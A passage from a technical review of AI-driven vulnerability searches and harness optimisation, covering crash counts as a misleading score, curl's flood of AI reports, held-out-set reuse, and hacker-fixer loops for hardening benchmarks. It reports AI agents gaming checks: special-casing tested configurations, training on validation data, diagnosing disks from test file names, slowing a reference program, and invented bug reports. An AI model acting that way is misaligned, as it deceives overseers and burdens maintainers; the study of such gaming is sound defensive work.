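Even with three versions, a crash from an unrelated bug earns no credit. Yet the work on SEC-bench Pro also uncovered a new way to escape V8's sandbox, for which Google paid a $20,000 reward. Finding such bugs is the goal of a search for new vulnerabilities, but no developer has yet written a fix to grade them against.

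*PatchIsland* (2026) describes a partial solution in which AI agents write the fixes. The system runs each new crashing input on versions of the program that it has already patched, and if one of the patches stops the crash, it treats the crash as a duplicate. A good patch to `copy_field` would reduce agent A's five crashes to one. But if the patch added a length check only to the PNG parser, the other four crashes would still count as new. If it disabled `load_image`, all three of the library's bugs would be counted as one.

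## When is a crash not a vulnerability worth finding?

Even if a crash count included each underlying bug exactly once, it could be a poor guide to security, because a crash only shows that a program failed on some input in a test set-up. The test code may have caused the failure, or the crash may be harmless, impossible for an attacker to trigger, already known, or too minor to justify the work of handling it.

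### Crashes that the fuzz driver causes

A fuzz driver calls a library's functions directly, and libraries have rules for how their functions should be called. Suppose the image library's documentation requires programs to stop if `load_image` returns nothing. A driver that skips this check and passes the empty result to `resize_image` will crash on every malformed file. The sanitizer reports an invalid read, and the call stack includes the library's functions. A photo viewer that follows the documentation never crashes this way, so the library's developers would close the report as misuse.

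Language models write many drivers like this. In *Thinking More, Harnessing Better*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their driver generator, SynapseFlow, with three others on open-source C projects. All four used the same language model. They fuzzed each driver for 24 hours, discarded crashes in the drivers' own code, grouped the rest by call stack and examined them by hand.

| Generator | Distinct crashes | Genuine bugs | Genuine bugs in standard functions |
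|---|---|---|---|
| PromeFuzz | 49 | 21 | 0 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 47 | 1 | 0 |
| SynapseFlow | 40 | 31 | 7 |
| CKGFuzzer | 36 | 2 | 0 |

An optimiser that compared tools by crash count would keep PromeFuzz. It would also choose OSS-Fuzz-Gen, which found one genuine bug, over SynapseFlow, which found 31. SynapseFlow's developers judged for themselves which crashes were genuine bugs, but bias towards their own tool is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

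What counts as a genuine vulnerability is partly a matter of opinion. Of SynapseFlow's 31 bugs, 17 are in functions marked as unsafe, whose callers must guarantee valid arguments, and seven are in deprecated functions. Developers had confirmed five of the remaining seven. One of the bugs, in the XML library expat, occurs when a caller supplies a buffer too small for the structure that a function writes into it. Whether the fault lies with expat or the caller depends on what expat's developers promise its users.

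Simple checks can remove most false crashes before fuzzing starts. Sherman and Nagy (2025), in *No Harness, No Problem*, built a generator called OGHarn that puts each driver through three of them:

1. The driver must compile.
2. It must run on 5 to 11 sample files, some valid and some malformed, without crashing. The valid files must not produce error messages either.
3. Valid files must exercise more of the library's code than malformed ones, and the valid files must not all exercise the same amount.

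Across 20 libraries, OGHarn's drivers reported 41 bugs, and the libraries' developers confirmed all of them. Hopper, an earlier generator, reported 10 real bugs and 54 false ones, 45 of which came from invalid data or arguments. The less accurate tool again has the higher raw count, 64 to 41.

The checks have a drawback, since OGHarn's drivers typically covered about 30% less code than Hopper's. A rule against crashing on sample files also discards any driver that exposes a real bug on one of them. The checks are designed to catch mistakes, so they could miss a driver from an optimiser that is rewarded for false crashes. Such a driver could behave correctly on the sample files and misuse the library on all other inputs.

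### Harmless, unreachable and known crashes

Developers sometimes add checks that call `abort` when an internal value is impossible, because stopping is safer than carrying on with corrupt data. If this happens in a tool that converts one image at a time, the user loses one conversion, but an attacker could trigger the same abort in a server to take the service down for thousands of users.

Memory limits are similar. If a file header gives an image's size as two billion by two billion pixels, `load_image` requests more memory than any machine has. In an ordinary build, the request fails and the library can return an error. By default, AddressSanitizer treats the request itself as an error and stops the program. Developers do sometimes fix such problems. Three of OGHarn's 41 confirmed bugs were oversized memory requests.

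Anyone who counts crashes has to decide which failures to include. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents search open-source code for memory errors and submit inputs to a server, which replayed each one in a fresh container. The researchers counted sanitizer reports, aborts and segmentation faults (attempts to use memory that the program may not touch) as crashes, but not timeouts, forced kills or memory leaks. After each session, a separate program replayed the saved inputs and counted the distinct crash signatures that still appeared.

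This rule leaves out many resource problems but counts every deliberate abort. It also doesn't count an input that makes a server hang, even though that can be a real vulnerability. The study calls its totals "confirmed vulnerabilities", but describes the signature count as a proxy for them.

Many repeatable crashes are still out of an attacker's reach. An attacker can usually choose the data a program receives, such as a file or a server's reply, but not the calls the program makes to its libraries. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool and library with billions of installations. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he writes that many recent AI-assisted reports depend on sequences of calls or combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Others describe a fault that occurs every time, so any programmer who wrote code that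 triggers it would notice immediately.

A working attack does not prove that a vulnerability is worth finding. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Mei and colleagues (2026) had agents look for vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications. The agents reported more than 200, each with an attack they had run against a local copy. A second automated pass kept only those that a remote attacker could control, about half. The researchers checked these by hand and still found many false reports. In one, an automated workflow exposed cloud credentials, but only a developer who already had access to the organisation's account could start it.

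A crash can also come from a real, reachable bug that is already known. Bajaj and colleagues searched for bugs in the published source code of XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. That code lags behind the version on Apple's devices, so some of the bugs they found had already been fixed. Researchers who run similar tools on the same project also find the same bugs. A crash count doesn't exclude bugs that other people have reported, so rediscovering a bug raises the score as much as finding a new one.

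### Real but minor

In November 2026, curl received 45 vulnerability reports at once from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic's models scan open-source projects that have signed up. The reports came with inputs or programs to reproduce the problems. Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
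|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, so most were technically sound and wrong only about the security impact. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability.

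OSS-Scanner's results show that well-tested software can have far more reproducible faults than vulnerabilities, although OSS-Scanner does not optimise crash counts. A score of one point per reproducible fault would have been about eight times the number of vulnerabilities, and none of the five vulnerabilities was serious.

### Flaws that cause no crash

A sanitizer has no information about what a program is supposed to do. Suppose a photo-sharing site puts each photo's number in the photo's web address, and a visitor can open a stranger's private photo by changing the number. The server reads the right amount of memory and sends a well-formed reply, so the crash count stays at zero even though this may be the worst flaw on the site.

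Bajaj and colleagues point out that a general tool has nothing to detect when a permission check is missing, because the missing code is required only by the application's own rules. They had agents work out what each web application was meant to allow, and found several critical vulnerabilities this way.

Even code without memory errors can have many such flaws. The same researchers had agents rewrite 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. They gave the agents details of past vulnerabilities in the originals that weren't memory errors, and told the agents to avoid them. In a single search, another agent still found an average of several old vulnerabilities in each rewrite. A crash count would probably miss most of these.

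Optimising a harness for crash counts favours versions that don't look for flaws that cause no crash. Suppose a harness spends 30% of its time on permission errors and the rest on crashes. A version that drops the permission errors has 43% more time for crashes, so it will probably score higher and replace the original. Wang and Huang's model predicts this shift of effort towards measured quality.

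Agents can partly fill the gap by writing checks for a particular application. On the photo site, a check could crash the server whenever it sends a private photo to anyone but the photo's owner, so the permission error would count as a crash. But if the optimised agent writes its own checks, it can raise its score with checks that fail on harmless behaviour.

### The cost to maintainers

Confirming a suspected flaw takes far longer than suspecting one. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* analyses 300 sessions in which a small model, Qwen3.8-Flash, searched open-source projects for vulnerabilities. In the average session, the agent formed 32 suspicions and began checking 24 of them, but abandoned 63% of those checks. Checking took 73.8% of the time, and each suspicion took about 11 times as long to check as to form. Both of these time figures are upper bounds, because the researchers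 counted ambiguous steps as checking.

Agent scores measure only the agent's own work. An agent that reports a suspected fault without checking it saves most of its own time and leaves the checking to the maintainers. Even after a replay reproduces the crash, maintainers have to decide whether an attacker could reach the fault and how much harm it could do.

curl's recent history shows how this work has grown. In 2025 the project received three or four security reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Its security team had seven members, and assessing a report usually involved several of them and took from hours to days. Only about 5% of that year's reports proved to be vulnerabilities, a figure that Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) cite in *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*. Some were entirely invented.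 Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe one in which the faulty function did not exist and the debugging session was made up.

curl had been paying for valid reports. It ended this bug bounty on 1 February 2026, after the volume of worthless reports had worn the team down. The invented reports largely disappeared, but accurate ones then arrived in much larger numbers. The improvement can't be credited to the end of the bounty alone, because the AI tools also improved over the same period.

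In late October 2026, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October. If each report took two people two hours, that would be 40 hours of work a day. Stenberg spent most of that week sorting the reports, and the project had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting.

The maintainers can't ignore minor reports, because if curl refuses a CVE number for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organisation can assign one. Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity findings in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws.

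None of this work lowers a crash score. If an optimiser gets a point for each crash and maintainers have to assess it, the optimiser is hardly penalised for sending a hundred doubtful reports.

### Serious flaws among the crashes

Some crashes do reveal dangerous flaws. In October 2026, curl fixed a use-after-free in how it handles HTTP/2 uploads. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. The project rated it high, as it had only two other flaws since 2021, and brought its next release forward by a few weeks. According to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026), a malicious server can trigger the error, and under strict conditions an attacker can run code on the user's machine.

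AddressSanitizer detects errors of this type, so a search scored by crash count could in principle find one like it. But it would add only one point to the score, the same as an unreachable abort. Even in a count of confirmed vulnerabilities, it would add no more than any of the other 23 that curl published with that release.

AgentFlow is still the most direct evidence that such a search can find serious flaws. It found ten Chrome vulnerabilities that Google accepted, including one that Chrome rated critical. Bajaj and colleagues offer further support, although they did not optimise an agent to raise a score. They used language models to direct a fuzzer and found about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel. More than 20 of the bugs already have CVE numbers, but the researchers are still reporting the rest, so it is not yet known what share of them are vulnerabilities.

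One of those bugs was in code that sends the same network packet through several devices. If another thread added a device at the wrong moment, the kernel freed the packet's data and then used it again. Continuous fuzzing had missed the bug for more than four years because fuzzers favour inputs that reach new code, and this error led to no new code until the two threads collided. The agent identified the related functions and directed the fuzzer to them. The researchers later turned the crash into a working attack, for which Google paid $10,000, but a human expert had to solve the hardest step.

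AI-assisted searches with other goals have also done well. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) reports that engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. Stenberg credits the skilled people behind the tools as well as the accuracy of the findings. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that they assessed.

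Vulnerabilities in general also seem to be getting more severe. After adjusting for changes in who issued the records and in the types of flaw, Lbath and colleagues found that the share of new CVE records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. This is weak evidence about AI searches, because fewer than 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder.

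### Four remedies compared

Four remedies address the value of a crash rather than the count. They differ greatly in speed and in who pays for them.

| Remedy | What it removes | Speed and cost | How an optimiser could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Invented and unrepeatable crashes | 10 to 30 seconds of machine time per input | Cause repeatable crashes through a faulty driver |
| Reachability check | Faults behind conditions that no input can meet | Automatic for short paths, with people needed for the rest | Start the path beyond the check that would stop an attacker |
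| Severity weights | Much of the credit for minor bugs | Immediate if a model assigns them, slower if developers do | Exaggerate the severity or collect many minor bugs |
| Vendor confirmation | Most misuse, unreachable faults and known bugs | Hours to days of the vendor's time per report | Send many reports and target lenient projects |

Replaying the input is fast enough to do for every crash, and it would have immediately exposed the invented reports sent to curl. A replay is much stronger evidence if the input goes to the finished program instead of the fuzz driver, because a malformed PNG that crashes a real photo viewer can't be the driver's fault. This is harder for a library like curl, because thousands of applications use it in different ways and an agent can write a new application that misuses the library.

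Bajaj and colleagues tested reachability with symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead to a given line. Most of the agents' suspicions about Windows drivers were false, and symbolic execution eliminated many of them, such as overflows that an earlier length check prevented. The researchers limited the calculation to three layers of function calls to keep it manageable, so a fault that passed the check could still be unreachable from outside the program. The agent also wrote the script for each check and supplied some of the memory contents the check assumed, so an agent optimised to pass could choose assumptions that make an impossible fault look possible.

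No reachability check can settle every case. The main purpose of *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* was to protect software with decoys, pieces of code that look vulnerable but can't run. One type of decoy runs only if an input x satisfies

$$x^2 \equiv A \pmod N$$

Here N is the product of two large secret primes, and the defender chooses A so that no solution exists. Someone who knows the primes can verify this quickly, but cryptographers believe that doing so without them is infeasible. With five decoys in each code base, agents found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer distinct crashes, depending on the model. The researchers ran each configuration only once, but the number fell for all five models. An agent never gets credit for a decoy under replay, because no input can make the decoy crash, but replay also can't show that the code is safe.

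A severity-weighted score depends on who rates the severity. Suppose a low-severity flaw earns one point, a medium one earns three, and an ordinary bug earns nothing. The 45 curl reports would earn 47 points under Anthropic's ratings but only five under the maintainers' verdicts. Stenberg notes that researchers almost never understate the severity of what they report. An optimiser that could influence its own ratings would have the same incentive to rate severity high.

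Vendor confirmation comes closest to the goal, because the people who maintain the software judge the harm, but it is too slow to guide most searches. Waiting two days for verdicts in each of 20 rounds would stretch a search from a few hours to 40 days. Standards also differ between vendors and change over time. Lbath and colleagues report that the share of reports maintainers confirmed ranges from 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Because curl applied a stricter standard in 2026, the same finding could have been confirmed in spring and rejected in autumn.

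The remedies take such different amounts of time that it makes sense to use them in sequence, starting with the quickest. Replaying 200 crashes at 20 seconds each takes about 67 minutes of machine time, while assessing all 200 by hand at half a day each takes 100 working days. If replay and reachability checks removed 90% of them, the vendor would still need ten working days to assess the remaining 20.

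## How can the search be set up so that the score stays informative?

Designers can keep a score informative without changing the verifier. They can limit the information the optimiser receives about the evaluation, change how it selects the final candidate, or stop the search earlier.

### How a held-out set wears out

The first measurement on a held-out set is fair because nothing in the harness depends on that set. If the optimiser then uses the result to decide what to keep, the harness comes to depend on the set, and the next measurement is biased.

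Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier can beat 50% on new data of this kind. Each of the 500 attributes fitted the held-out labels slightly by chance, and the classifier combined these chance fits. A harness search has the same problem if it uses the held-out tasks to decide which new prompt lines to keep.

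Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measures the wear in bits of feedback. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let the optimiser receive k bits about N held-out tasks drawn at random. With probability 1 − β, the measured score then exceeds the true score by no more than

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

This holds for any optimiser, including one that is trying to inflate the score. On 89 tasks at 95% confidence, r is 14 points with no feedback and 31 points if the optimiser gets one yes-or-no answer about each of 20 harnesses. Most searches overfit far less than this worst case, but the formula guarantees little when the task set is small.

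### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a remedy for inflated scores in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly and see a score each time. A team can inflate its score by submitting sets of random answers, keeping those that beat chance and combining them by majority vote. With k submissions and n held-out examples, the inflation can grow as √(k/n).

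The Ladder withholds most of the feedback:

1. It scores the new candidate on the held-out set.
2. If the score beats the last reported score by more than a fixed margin, it reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise it repeats the last reported score.

Here is an invented run with a margin of 5 points:

| Candidate | Measured score | Has to exceed | Reported score |
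|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | – | 60 |
| 2 | 64 | 65 | 60 |
| 3 | 68 | 65 | 70 |
| 4 | 73 | 75 | 70 |
| 5 | 76 | 75 | 75 |

The optimiser gets no signal that candidate 2 did slightly better than candidate 1, so it can't build on a difference that may be luck. The drawback is that it also gets no signal about candidate 4, which scored 5 points more than candidate 3.

The method works because the reported score can rise only about 20 times between 0 and 100, however many candidates the optimiser submits. Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the reported score stays close to the true score of the best candidate so far. With a suitable margin, the error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n held-out examples, so the number of submissions affects this bound only through its logarithm. The proof covers any strategy the optimiser might use, but it assumes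 that the held-out examples are independent random draws from the work of interest and that the optimiser gets no other information about them.

The guarantee requires far more tasks than agent benchmarks have. By the explicit form of the bound, a search over 60 harnesses with a 5-point margin would need about 38,000 held-out tasks to keep the error below 10 points with 95% confidence. Parallel searches need even more if each has its own Ladder on the same tasks and they share information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a sample requirement that grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

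Blum and Hardt also give a version without a fixed margin, in which a new candidate has to beat the current best by at least one standard error of the difference between their scores. In the earlier example with 19 uncertain tasks out of 89, that is about 3.5 points. An equally good harness would still pass by luck about 16% of the time. When they applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, withholding information barely changed the rankings.

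### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, gives the optimiser full access to the search set and uses the held-out set only to check for overfitting. The designer chooses a threshold and a budget, and the procedure then handles each candidate as follows:

1. It computes the candidate's score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, plus a little random noise, it returns the search-set score. The optimiser learns only that the two roughly agree.
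3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points and the budget is five. A harness that scores 80% on the search set and 78% on the held-out set gets the answer 80%. A second harness scores 88% and 79%. This gap exceeds the threshold, so the harness gets an answer near 79% and the budget falls to four.

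The procedure guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true score until the budget runs out. The number of candidates can be exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. The held-out examples again have to be independent random draws that the optimiser can access only through the procedure.

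In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 informative attributes, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout. However, they used much less noise than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, 60 candidates and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the held-out set would need about 1.3 million tasks for each unit of budget.

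### One-bit feedback in an agent search

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu used a form of the Ladder in a search run by agents. The agents, based on Claude, developed machine-learning models for eight tasks, such as image classification and language modelling. After each submission, the agent learned only whether the new model beat the best one so far. On all eight tasks, these agents matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw numerical scores, when measured on a separate holdout.

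This is good evidence that coarse feedback need not reduce performance, but it doesn't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice, because the agents that saw numerical scores did not overfit either. The validation sets for the seven tasks other than language modelling had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and on the five classification tasks the guaranteed bound on the error was between about 0.6 and 2.5 points. With 89 tasks and 60 submissions, the simple form of the same bound is about 32 points at the fifth improvement.

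Bertran and colleagues restricted only what the agents learned about the validation set, and let them study the training data freely. Their result therefore need not conflict with Meta-Harness, whose optimiser did much better with raw traces than with scores alone. A harness search could give the optimiser full traces from the search tasks, but only a yes or no from a separate validation set.

The harness searches in earlier sections use neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout. A simpler practice is to split the tasks once and release only one number from the held-out part. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) does this for self-improving agents, and uses that number to watch for overfitting, not to choose candidates. On its largest suite, the pass rate rose 11.1 points on 81 search cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The paper describes a coincidence as unlikely, but 10.5 points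 is only two of the 19 cases, so luck is still a plausible explanation. Its other held-out sets have four to eight cases, and it skips the split for suites with fewer than 20 cases.

### Held-out tasks the optimiser can guess

Limiting the feedback doesn't help if the optimiser can work out what the held-out tasks are. Gallego had three language models speed up programs for graphics processors. The search measured each program on a few configurations, such as certain problem sizes, and a final test used one configuration the search had never measured. Of 53 programs that became faster on the measured configurations, 16 did not keep their speedup on the new one.

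In nine of the 16, the program had adapted to the measured configurations. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, wrote a fast path for the one polynomial degree that the search tested. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on that degree, but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out degree. Nobody had told the models to game the test. Eight of the nine programs were slower than the original on the held-out configuration but still gave correct answers, so a final check for correctness alone would have missed them.

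The instructions for three tasks accidentally named the held-out configuration, and some models wrote a special path for that too. When Gallego removed the name and repeated the search, these paths disappeared. In one case, speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original. Gallego recommends held-out conditions that a model can neither look up nor list, such as a different distribution of inputs. For coding agents, tasks from other repositories serve a similar purpose, as in the test of TransHarness.

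### MetaVul

*MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, October 2026) combines several of these safeguards in one harness search. The agent reads a single C or C++ function and decides whether it is vulnerable. Each function comes in two versions, one with the flaw and one with the fix. The main score, pairwise accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one, so an agent that flags everything scores zero.

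The search uses 202 validation pairs. In each round the optimiser reads the earlier harnesses, their scores and their individual predictions alongside the correct labels, and writes a new harness. A separate agent then applies the new harness in a fresh session for every function, without access to the labels or the optimiser's files. The final measurement uses 430 pairs from another dataset, PrimeVul, which the optimiser never sees. Ceka and colleagues found five PrimeVul pairs that also appeared in the validation set and removed them.

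The search can return several harnesses, as Meta-Harness does. This set, called a frontier, contains every harness that no other candidate matches or beats on both metrics. The second metric, the joint hit rate, is the share of correctly flagged functions for which the agent also identifies the right type of flaw and at least one correct line.

Ceka and colleagues ran the search once with each of four models. The gains in pairwise accuracy over the starting harness, in percentage points, were:

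| Model | Validation pairs | Unseen PrimeVul pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 21.3 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.8 | 25.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.3 | 8.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.4 | 5.6 |

Three of the four gains shrank by roughly half or more on PrimeVul. Overfitting or the difference between the datasets could explain this. The harnesses also helped four models not used in the search, by 4.7 to 14.7 points, with the largest gain for Claude Opus 5. These results are strong evidence that a harness search can produce improvements that carry over.

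The figures are for the best harness on each frontier. If Ceka and colleagues picked that harness by its PrimeVul result, the held-out gains are slightly too high, since one frontier had five harnesses to choose from. GLM-5.3's frontier had only one, so its 5.6-point gain is unaffected.

The main score rose and the frontier harnesses produced 33% to 60% fewer false alarms on the validation set, but they generally missed more vulnerabilities. Only 10 of the 40 new harnesses located the flaw better than the starting harness. Absolute performance also remained low. With GPT-4o, the best harness tested got 100 of the 430 pairs right, compared with 71 for the starting harness.

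### Re-running the finalists

The least compute-intensive way to protect against luck, the regressional form of Goodhart's law, is to rerun the best few candidates and ignore their original scores. This lowers the reported score without making the harness any worse. In the example with 89 tasks, the winner of 60 equally good harnesses scores 5.7 points too high on average. Rerunning five finalists four times each takes 1,780 attempts, a third as many as the search itself. If the finalists are equally good, the best new average is only about 1.4 points too high, and further runs of the winner alone would remove that error too.

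Without such runs, small differences are hard to interpret. In *HARBOR*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) tuned a harness by hand on Terminal-Bench 2. One round solved 17 tasks, compared with 15 for the original harness. They describe this as a clean win, although a difference of two tasks is well within the noise in the worked example. The next two rounds added more published techniques and solved only 13 and 12 tasks.

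Fresh runs don't remove overfitting, so the search still needs a held-out set.

### Several metrics instead of one

A second metric mainly addresses the shift of effort towards whatever the score covers. It also limits causal Goodhart, because an edit that artificially raises one metric may lower the other.

In the image library example from the section on crash counts, agent A has five signatures from one bug, and agent B has two signatures from three bugs. If the search also counts the distinct functions in which crashes occur, A has one and B has two. Both agents are then on the frontier, so the search keeps B. Someone still has to choose between them, because the second metric doesn't show which is better.

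A frontier also keeps harnesses that nobody would use, such as one that solves one more task than any other but costs 50 times as much to run. *CAPO* (2026) points out that a prompt on the frontier can still violate every limit that users care about, and instead optimises performance subject to a threshold for each limit. The best candidate within those limits may have a lower pass rate than the best candidate overall. Using several metrics also protects against gaming only if they fail in different ways. A second metric from the same test script adds little protection, because a trick that corrupts the script can raise both.

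### Stopping early

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Stopping the search early may therefore avoid the last two, but it does little to reduce the effect of luck. Stopping after 20 equally good harnesses instead of 60 lowers the expected error in the winner's score by only about a point.

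How much a shorter search lowers the final score depends on the task. *VeRO* (2026) ran harness searches with budgets from 2 to 32 and measured the results on held-out tasks. On two sets of reasoning questions, the budget made no clear difference. On a simulated retail service desk, the held-out score kept rising with the budget, from 41.2% at the smallest to 52.8% at the largest.

It is also hard to know when to stop the search. MetaVul's patience rule ends it after several rounds without a better validation score. This saves money but can't detect gaming, because a gamed score keeps rising. A rule that stops when a held-out score begins to fall could detect gaming, but it has to check the held-out set every round, which makes that score less reliable over time. Stopping early would also not have reliably helped in the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment, where the gamed agent was only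 two edits from the original.

### Choosing at random among good options

The candidate with the top score is the one whose score is most likely to contain an extreme error. Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilisers (announced in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015) proposes picking at random from the best candidates instead of taking the top one.

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, a range of options that people consider acceptable on the whole. It ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one harness in a thousand contains a trick that passes every task, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks one at most 1% of the time, however high its score. This limit addresses the extremal form of Goodhart's law and rare, very large errors.

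Suppose a search covers 60 independent harnesses, and quality and luck each vary with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Picking at random from the top six instead of taking the top scorer then lowers the score by about 2 points on average and true quality by about 1 point. It also reduces the chance of ending up with the trick from about 6% to 1%.

In a real search, later harnesses build on earlier high scorers, so the candidates are not independent draws. One successful trick can spread to most of the top six, and a random pick among them then gives little protection. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. A designer could use independent proposals from a model that has not seen any scores, but this discards most of the information gained from failures.

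*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that quantilising takes a lot of computation and adds little safety, since a quantiliser becomes more dangerous the more its power exceeds that of its base distribution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation in general provides too little safety for the performance it gives up, because it restricts all of an agent's planning. That objection is weaker for harness selection, where the loss in the example is about a point of quality and the agent itself can still work at full strength.

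### Tricks that work on every task

Comparing the verifier's results on some tasks with its results on a held-out set exposes tricks that depend on particular tasks, because those tricks stop working elsewhere. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents often trained their models on that data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the separate holdout.

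A trick that works on every task leaves no gap between the search score and the sealed score. Suppose a harness tells the agent to add the file that makes SWE-bench Verified's test software report a pass for everything. The harness would score 100% on both the search set and a sealed set graded by the same software. The Ladder would report the new score, because the gain exceeds any reasonable margin. Thresholdout would confirm the score without reducing its budget, because the two sets agree, and fresh runs of the finalists would give 100% again. Only a repaired verifier or a different kind of check would expose the trick.

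## How can the verifier be hardened and the winning agent checked?

A trick that works on every task still works on held-out sets and in fresh runs, so designers also have to repair the verifier or check the winning agent another way.

### Agents that attack and repair the verifier

Language models can do much of the repair work. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) begins with an audit of 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. The researchers told three models to pass each task without solving it, and did not let them read the verifier's code. Another model then judged whether each passing attempt was a hack. At least one hack succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 on Terminal-Bench 2. The researchers checked 49 of the 323 by hand and found no false positives.

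One of these tasks was to write a program that diagnoses failing disks. The names of the test files contained words such as "healthy" and "failing", so the agent wrote a program that diagnosed the disks from the file names instead of the data.

The 16% is probably a lower bound, because a task counted as hackable only if one of the three models hacked it. BenchJack, which could read the evaluators' code, broke nearly every task on Terminal-Bench.

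Zhong and colleagues then built a loop with three agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver.

1. **Attack.** The hacker tries to pass the task without doing it. If it fails three times in a row, the loop ends.
2. **Repair.** The fixer reads the record of a successful attack and changes the verifier, or the task's environment, to block it.
3. **Confirm.** The solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.

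The loop runs for up to ten rounds per task. The hacker can read the verifier's code, and fixers share their repairs across tasks that use the same test software.

Reading the code helps the hacker find attacks that others miss. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, scores an agent's program by its speed relative to a reference program. One hacker found the reference program in memory and gave it extra work, which made its own program look 93,862 times as fast. None of 49 attempts without access to the code used this attack.

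The loop's agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacked the repaired verifiers, sometimes following published exploits that the loop had not used. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Type of attempt | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack using a published exploit | 62 | 0 | 50 | 39 |
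| Attack without hints | 76 | 0 | 39 | 17 |
| Honest attempt | 98 | 98 | 76 | 65 |

The second 98 came from an extra correction. The loop's own final verifier for KernelBench rejected every honest solution, because the researchers had used the reference program in place of a solver to save time. Among other things, the fixer had blocked a function that the task's instructions present as the normal way to load custom code. The reference program never calls that function, so the loop didn't detect the mistake. One more call to the fixer, with an example of a rejected solution, solved the problem without letting any of the attacks through.

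The zeros on KernelBench also apply to a fixed set of attacks, which the researchers collected once and regraded against each new version of the verifier. This is a reasonable test for attackers who get no feedback, but an optimiser gets feedback and can adapt. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run stopped.

On Terminal-Bench, the researchers used 77 tasks and a real solver. Attacks without hints succeeded less than half as often after the repairs. The share of tasks on which at least one of three such attacks succeeded fell from 56% to 30%. This share matters more than the success rate of individual attacks because an optimiser keeps whatever works.

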